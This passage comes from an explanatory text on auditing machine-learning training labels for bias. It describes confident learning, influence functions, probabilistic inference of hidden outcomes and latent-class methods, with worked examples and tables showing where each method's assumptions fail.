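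2. For each class, calculate a threshold: the average probability that the model gives to that class among the cases labelled with it.
3. For each case, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the one with the highest probability.
4. If that class differs from the recorded label, mark the label as suspect.
5. Count the cases for each combination of recorded and apparent class, then scale the counts to match the number of cases with each recorded label. This gives an estimate of the error rates.
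6. Remove the suspect cases and retrain, giving more weight to the classes that lost more cases.

The separate thresholds matter when one class is rare. Suppose people labeled positive have an average predicted probability of 0.40 of being positive, and people labeled negative have an average of 0.85 of being negative. These averages are the thresholds. Someone labeled negative with a predicted probability of 0.45 of being positive has a 0.55 probability of being negative, so they exceed the positive threshold but not the negative one. Their label is therefore suspect, even though the predicted probability of a negative outcome is higher.

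Confident learning works better for clear photographs than for events that nobody can predict well. A person with a 45% risk of reoffending may have no new arrest because they did not reoffend. Confident learning would mark many such people as mislabelled even if the records were perfect.

Without a better outcome to check against, the method assumes that label errors depend only on the true class and that the model can recognise that class despite the errors. The first assumption is doubtful in a fairness audit, where auditors suspect that errors also depend on group. The second assumption fails when the model has learned the errors, because its predictions then agree with the wrong labels.

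#### A test on image outlines

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the source of the earlier example of shrunken outlines of women's faces, also tested confident learning as an audit tool. The researchers applied it to each pixel, with "inside the outline" and "outside" as the classes. They divided the number of suspect pixels by the area inside at least one of the two outlines, the recorded one and the model's, and compared the result between groups.

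The method worked when the bias was moderate. The suspect rate for men stayed at about 3%, while the rate for women rose from 3.1% with the original outlines to 9.3% when the researchers shrank a quarter of them and 15.0% when they shrank half. Most of the suspect pixels lay just outside the shrunken outlines, which also showed the direction of the error.

As the bias became more severe, the suspect rate fell. The table compares the rate for all faces, which an auditor could calculate, with a check on the women's faces that needs the original outlines:

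| Women's outlines shrunk | Suspect rate, all faces, using the recorded outlines | Error rate, women, using the original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

When every woman's outline was too small, the model learned to draw small outlines for women, so few pixels looked suspect. An auditor would have judged this dataset cleaner than the one with a quarter of its outlines altered.

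The audit also missed a subtler bias in microscope images of cells. The researchers tinted some images and gave them looser outlines, which changed about 4% of the pixels. Before they loosened the outlines, the suspect rate was already about 10% for the tinted images, compared with 7.6% for the others, and it stayed at about 10% afterward. An auditor could have mistaken the original difference for label bias and would have seen no sign of the bias the researchers added.

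Similar doubts apply to a set of skin photographs. Before the researchers changed anything, the suspect rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those lesions may have been harder for the model to find. The researchers describe their figures as indicators of possible label bias, not estimates of the true error rate.

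### Tracing wrong predictions back to training labels

Influence functions start from the model's mistakes and look for the training cases that contributed to them. The direct approach would be to retrain the model without each training case in turn, which is far too slow for a large dataset. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. For a training case *j* and a test case *k*, the score is approximately

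influence of *j* on *k* = −(gradient for *k*) × *M*⁻¹ × (gradient for *j*).

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the gradient for a case shows how its loss changes with each parameter. *M*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive score means that giving case *j* more weight in training would increase the loss on case *k*, so *j* is harmful to that prediction.

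Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, calculated each training case's average influence on the misclassified test cases and flagged the training cases with high averages as suspect. They first tried this on handwritten 4s and 9s, after relabelling a random 20% of the training 9s as 4s. At a suitable cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.40% of the correct ones.

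It did much worse on chest X-rays in which the researchers had relabelled as negative 20% of the cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Mislabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but so did many correctly labelled ones. For one misclassified X-ray that the researchers examined, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, and some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts. The network has 11 million parameters, too many to calculate *M* in full, so Jørgensen and colleagues used only its last layer. They suggest that this approximation may partly explain the weaker results.

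Both experiments altered only the training labels. The method therefore assumes that the test labels are right, but an auditor of real records usually can't assume this. Suppose the records omit some cases of heart disease in women, and the model correctly predicts the disease in a woman whose test label is "healthy". The audit would count this prediction as a mistake and look for the training cases behind it. The cases it identified as most harmful would probably be women with correctly recorded heart disease, because the model learned to recognise the disease from them.

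If the model has instead learned to miss the disease, its prediction matches the wrong test label, so there is no recorded mistake to trace and the wrong training labels look helpful. Neither experiment tested for demographic bias, because the labels were wrong for a particular digit or diagnosis rather than for a particular group of people.

### Inferring the hidden outcome

An analyst can treat the true outcome as a hidden variable and estimate its probability for each person, instead of looking for individual errors. Anchlia and Choi (2023) do this in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*. They assume that the true outcome is independent of group, so the same share of people in every group has a positive true outcome. They also assume that errors in the record are random among people with the same group and true outcome.

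In a small example from the paper, two groups have 100 people each, and 40 in each group are truly positive. A classifier finds 30 of those 40 in each group, so its sensitivity is 75% in both. An audit that uses biased labels instead measures its sensitivity as 35/55, or 64%, in the first group and 20/40, or 50%, in the second.

The auditor counts each person as a fraction of a positive, equal to their inferred probability of being truly positive. In the first group, the classifier flags 35 people with positive labels, each with an 86% chance of being truly positive, which adds up to 30. It doesn't flag the other 20 people with positive labels, each with a 50% chance, which adds up to 10. Nobody in this group with a negative label is truly positive, so the estimated sensitivity is 30/40, which is correct.

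The example takes these probabilities from the known true labels, but an auditor has to estimate them. Anchlia and Choi tested this on simulated data with both true and biased labels. For a model trained on the true labels, the gap in sensitivity between groups was 19.7 points when measured on the true labels, 4.1 points on the biased labels, and 17.4 points when estimated from the inferred labels.

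This check isn't possible on real data. On COMPAS and Adult, the inferred labels agreed with the recorded ones for 98% and 97% of people. Anchlia and Choi take this as a sign that the inferred labels are reasonable, but a method that copied the recorded labels would agree 100% of the time. On Adult, the largest gap in error rates for an ordinary model was about 25 points using the recorded labels and 46 using the inferred probabilities, and nothing in the dataset shows which figure is closer to the truth.

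For the groups with recorded rates of 20% and 30%, the method would attribute the entire difference to errors in the records, because its assumption rules out a real difference. The inference does not use the classifier under audit, so errors the classifier has learned do not directly affect the estimates. But the inference model learns from the same kind of records. If those records miss people with particular features, such as women with unusual symptoms, the inference model can mistake them for true negatives, just as the classifier does.

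#### Latent-class methods

Medical researchers often have to judge a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough if everyone in two populations takes both. Such methods are called latent-class methods because the true class, ill or healthy, is hidden.

Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination add up to 100%, so a population provides three independent figures, and two populations provide six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the share of people who are ill in each population. With as many figures as unknowns, the researchers can generally solve for all six, provided that:

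- the tests err independently among people in the same true state;
- each test has the same error rates in both populations;
- the two populations have different rates of illness.

If two demographic groups served as the populations, the second condition would rule out the label bias the auditor is looking for. The method would count the difference between 20% and 30% as real, whereas under Anchlia and Choi's assumption it is an error in the records.

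An auditor who can rule out false positives needs only two sources and can analyse each group separately. Suppose that a confidential survey finds positives in 32% of each of the two groups:

| | Positive in the records | Positive in the survey | Positive in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| Second group | 30% | 32% | 24% |

The records contain half of the positives that the survey found in the first group and three-quarters of those it found in the second. If the two sources miss people independently, the records contain the same shares of all positives, so the true rate is 40% in both groups. The comparison gives this result even though the survey misses a fifth of the positives in each group.

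With the outcome missing, the audit has to assume that the two sources are independent, which is often doubtful. People who hide their offences from the police may also hide them from interviewers. The overlap between the two sources is then larger than it would be if they were independent, and the records look more complete than they are. Convictions are an even worse check on the records because they mostly depend on arrests.

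A model trained on the records is also a poor second source. Suppose it flags 22% of the first group, including 18 of every 20 people with a positive record. The records would seem to contain 18/22, or 82%, of all positives, and the estimated true rate would be 24% instead of 40%. If the model reproduced the records exactly, they would appear complete.
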